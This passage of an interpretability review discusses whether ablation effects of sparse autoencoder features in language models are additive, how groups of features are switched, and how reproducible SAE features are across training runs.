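The interaction between two features is the fall in the measured output when both are ablated together, minus the sum of the falls when each is ablated alone. If a component needs both features, that sum counts the same loss twice. If either feature is enough, ablating them one at a time makes it wrongly appear that neither matters. Layer normalisation also makes features interact, even when their directions are perpendicular, because it rescales the whole vector.

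*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) split each SAE feature's contribution into a part along the direction in which activations vary most and a part perpendicular to it. It then removed the whole contribution or just one part, and added up the increases in prediction loss for the 50 features with the largest effects. In GPT-2, the effects of removing each part separately summed to 4.77, close to the 4.83 for whole features. The parts' sum was 12% higher than the whole-feature total in Pythia-6.9B and 12% lower in Llama 3.1 8B.

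Two features can appear to interact only because of the measure used. KL divergence grows with the square of small changes in the logits, so if ablating either feature causes the same small shift and the two shifts add exactly, ablating both gives about four times the KL of ablating one, not twice. An additivity test should therefore use logits, or differences between them, before KL or loss.

### Measuring departures from additivity

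Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, directly tested whether the effects of features add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one token and removed random subsets of them, leaving everything else in place, including the reconstruction error. They scored the behaviour under study, such as copying a word or making a verb agree with its subject, after each removal. They then used 256 subsets to fit a model that gives each feature one fixed effect and adds these effects up, and tested its predictions on another 128 subsets.

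Their measure, the SAE Additivity Residual, is the share of the variation in the score that the best additive model fails to explain. It is zero if the effects add perfectly. When there are only two features and all four combinations are equally likely, it is:

```
residual = interaction² / (16 × variance of the four scores)
```

For the component above where either feature is enough, the four scores are 3, 3, 3 and 0. Their variance is 1.69 and the interaction is 3, so the residual is 0.33. The additive model explains two-thirds of the variation, even though adding the effects of separate ablations from the normal run would predict that ablating both features has no effect. The additive model does better because it is also fitted to combinations in which the other feature is already missing. A low residual therefore doesn't guarantee that the effects of single ablations from the normal run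 add up to the effect of ablating both features.

Ma and colleagues tested 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. The typical residual was above zero in all of them, but often small. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral 7B it was 0.022, so the additive model explained about 98% of the variation. Fitting the additive model to a limited sample adds some error to these estimates, but that can't explain the whole result, since artificial linear responses gave residuals of zero.

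They also compared SAE features with random mixtures of the same 16 contributions. The mixtures spanned the same space and had the same total, so they differed from the features only in how they divided it. SAE features had the lower residual in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour tested. For Mistral's subject–verb agreement, the mixtures had a residual of 0.120. The lower residuals are good evidence that SAE features are more than arbitrary axes, at least for the strongest features at one token. But each test followed a single behaviour, so it would have missed interactions that affected only unrelated tokens.

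Adding a term for each pair of features improved the predictions in all 18 combinations. The residual tended to be lower in later layers, including for the random mixtures, probably partly because fewer layers remain to create interactions.

The effects of steering were much less additive. Ma and colleagues combined 16 published steering directions in Llama 3.1 8B and measured the overall response on 1,400 exam questions. An additive model left 64% of the variation unexplained, and adding terms for pairs of directions reduced this to 39%. Someone who tests steering directions one at a time could badly misjudge what several of them do together.

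Large interactions also occur when parts of a model can replace one another. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied attention heads in GPT-2-small that pick the right name in sentences about two people, along with backup heads that take over when the main ones are missing. Ablating eleven of these heads one at a time lowered the model's preference for the right name by a total of 0.67, while ablating them together lowered it by 1.30. The effects of ablating a random set of eleven heads were approximately additive. The study tested heads rather than SAE features, but it shows that additivity among randomly chosen parts is weak evidence of additivity within a group that does one job.

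The opposite pattern appeared in a model trained on data from single cells instead of text. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) cites an earlier study by Kendiukhov that ablated 20 pairs of SAE features related to the same biological process. For every pair, ablating both features together had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, with a median ratio of 0.74. This ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how the effects were combined. If the calculation adds the sizes of the changes and ignores their directions, two equal changes at right angles give a ratio of 0.71 even when the features don't interact.

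### Switching groups of features

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found groups of related features by looking for features that are active together. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts on topics such as the capital of China, and linked SAE features in neighbouring layers if their activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. They dropped features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text. They matched some of the remaining groups to a concept, such as China, and others to a relation, such as "capital city".

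They then zeroed the group that matched the prompt and amplified another. In one case, they asked about China's currency but replaced the "China" and "currency" groups with those for "Nigeria" and "capital city". The model's most likely next token became "Abuja", with a probability of 70%.

The table shows how often such switches gave the intended answer. The last column is the product of the rates for switching only the concept and switching only the relation. This is the expected rate for switching both if the two switches succeed independently of each other.

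| Task | Concept switched | Relation switched | Both switched | Expected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% | 89% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% | 74% |
| Verb changes | 48% | 23% | 19% | 11% |

This is a rough check because the rates are averages over many cases. For country facts, the two switches hardly seem to interfere. For translation, they work less well together than expected. The higher rate for verbs may only mean that some verb tasks are easier to steer.

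Some failures mixed the original relation with the intended one. In one, Deng and colleagues started from a request for the antonym of "break" and tried to make the model capitalise "include" instead. The model answered "Exclude", a capitalised antonym of "include", so the antonym relation had survived the ablation.

Switching only the most influential feature in each group worked less often than switching the whole group. For country facts, it succeeded in 83% of cases for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model spreads a concept over many features. However, switching a group makes a larger total change than switching one feature, which could explain some of the group's advantage.

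The groups varied in how specific they were. The model answered every question correctly before ablation. Ablating the groups for country facts left its accuracy at 100% on verbs and 93% on translation, but ablating the groups for verbs lowered it to 73% on country facts and 64% on translation. Deng and colleagues chose the groups partly by hand, favouring ones whose ablation had a large or recognisable effect, so typical groups may be less specific. When they ablated the very common features they had left out, the output became incoherent. The groups seem to depend on these other features, which the model needs for almost everything.

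### How much depends on everything else

RogerDearnaley suggested that "(almost) everything depends on (almost) everything else". A good mechanical argument supports this, since ablating an active feature affects every later layer and should move almost every logit at least slightly. Duan found that steering one feature disturbs many later ones, and Ma and colleagues found nonzero residuals. Both results are consistent with RogerDearnaley's suggestion.

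The claim means little without a minimum effect size. If a change of 0.001 logits counts, the claim is true of nearly every active feature, and hardly any experiment could refute it. The country-fact groups are evidence against it if a change must alter an answer to count, since ablating them did not affect the verb task. One could test the claim by fixing a minimum effect in advance and counting the later features and tokens that change by more than that.

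Superposition theory leads to a more moderate view, in which features are separate units and the model tolerates interference between them. If so, the effects of ablating different features should mostly add, and side effects should look like noise and shrink as the overlap between features does. The low residuals and the advantage over random mixtures support this view. Large interactions between randomly chosen features would count against it, as would side effects that don't shrink when the overlap falls. The experiments that pushed directions apart, described in the previous section, gave mixed results on this last point.

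Two features can interact and still be separate units. To name the capital of China, for example, a model has to combine "China" with "capital city". If a component responds only when both features are active, ablating them together will have a different effect from the sum of ablating each alone. If all effects added perfectly, the later layers would do little more than sum the features' contributions to each token's score. Interactions threaten the idea of separate units only when they occur between features that don't need to be combined.

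### Different SAEs, different features

A more basic objection is that the features may belong to the SAE rather than to the language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit splits into smaller ones. The paper tests completeness and atomicity, mainly on SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2-small.

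Researchers tested whether a smaller SAE was complete by inserting features from a larger one. If a feature improved the reconstruction, the smaller SAE had been missing information. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the insertion counted it twice. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and an SAE with 768 features had nothing similar. On text where that feature was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 22% higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 13% higher.

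Leask and colleagues tested whether features can be broken into smaller units by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units and used about four to rebuild each direction. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into units for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with E.

The sparsity penalty can lead a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) to learn features that combine simpler ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two for each object, such as "blue" and "square". A larger SAE can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and use only one per object, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

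The choice between these dictionaries changes the result of an ablation test. Suppose a later neuron responds only to blue squares. The test shows an interaction between "blue" and "square" with the six-feature dictionary, but with the nine-feature dictionary it shows a simple effect from a single "blue square" feature and no interaction, even though the language model is the same. Whether feature effects are additive therefore depends on both the model and the dictionary.

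The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Being able to write a direction as a sum of others also doesn't show that the model uses those parts separately. Ablating the parts one at a time would help test this.

The features an SAE learns depend partly on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in those weights, using the same data in the same order. They then paired up the features and counted a pair as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared for an MLP layer in Pythia-160M, and 30% for one in Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of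 US Supreme Court cases.

An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), found that SAE training was robust to changes in the seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Paulo and Belrose point out that such reports came from smaller SAEs that used ReLU, while theirs mostly used TopK. They found that ReLU SAEs shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did.

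Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined this with 96 TopK SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable, returning in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, returning in at most 5%. The match rate is higher than in Paulo and Belrose's work partly because this test compared only decoder directions, which made matching easier. Features in ReLU SAEs were more stable. With a similar number of active features, 81% were stable and 0.3% unstable, though the SAEs' reconstructions were less accurate. Bloom's SAEs, which Udell recommended, also use ReLU, so most of their features would probably return in a new training run.

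The unstable features also seem to matter less. When Gerasimov and colleagues zeroed random sets of them, the model's predictions got only slightly worse, even when these sets were four times as large as the sets of stable features used for comparison. The unstable features of different SAEs also occupied much the same region of the residual stream, so each training run may divide that region differently. In an artificial test, features confined to a shared two-dimensional plane rarely reappeared individually, while features outside it nearly always did.

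These results weaken the view that SAE features are products of chance, but they don't show that the features are canonical. A stable feature could still be a compound like "blue square" that every SAE of that kind learns. The matching rule is also lenient. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so two "matching" features could have noticeably different effects. A stricter test would ablate both on the same tokens and compare the changes in the logits. Close agreement across seeds and sizes would be strong evidence against the idea that the features are only artifacts of the SAE.

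### Overlap as stored information

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that overlap between features stores useful information, whereas superposition theory treats it as a drawback. On this view, a model's activations represent both which concepts are present and how they combine. For example, "surprise" together with "birthday" suggests joy, while "surprise" together with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety. Apparent interference between features would then be part of the computation.

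Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 features on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B and added a second network that used the feature activations to correct the reconstruction. The second network had a linear part, which gave each feature its own correction, and a nonlinear part, which multiplied the activations of pairs of features and so contributed only when both were active. Training the SAE and the second network together lowered the reconstruction error by 41% and the KL divergence from the model's original predictions by 52%.

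Most of this improvement came from the linear part, which alone reduced the KL divergence by 50.9%. The nonlinear part, which represents pairs of features, reduced it by 8.6% alone. Both together reduced it by 51.9%, so adding the pairs to the linear part gained only one percentage point. The directions in the new system also overlapped about as much as those of an ordinary SAE. If overlap existed to store combinations of features, one might expect less of it once another part of the system could represent them.

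Claflin also looked for a causal effect. In texts that varied in formality and emotion, one combination feature stood out among 7,500. Clamping it changed the logits of four matching groups of words in a way that the separate effects of formality and emotion could not explain (p = 0.027). The evidence is modest because it comes from one selected feature and a few hand-picked words. It would be more convincing if many such features, chosen in advance, had the predicted effects on new texts.

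*PolySAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose decoder has terms for pairs and triplets of features. Some pairs had strong interaction terms even though they rarely occurred together, so the terms capture more than how often features coincide. In an ordinary SAE, by contrast, the covariance between two features' activations had a correlation of 0.82 with how often they were active together. This is unsurprising, because features that are often active together usually have a high covariance. Even if multiplying features helps the decoder reconstruct activations, that doesn't prove that the language model multiplies them too.

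A milder version of the idea has better support from the toy networks of Prieto and colleagues, where overlap carried information about which words go together. Those networks needed no separate code for combinations. If language models rely on this, pushing related directions apart should make their predictions worse. Miller and colleagues' experiments can't test this because they also involved retraining the language model, which could have learned to work without the overlap. Repeating the test on a model with frozen weights wouldn't be enough either, since its later layers were trained to use the old directions. A better test would require training two models from scratch, one with a penalty on overlap, and comparing how well they use words that tend to occur together.
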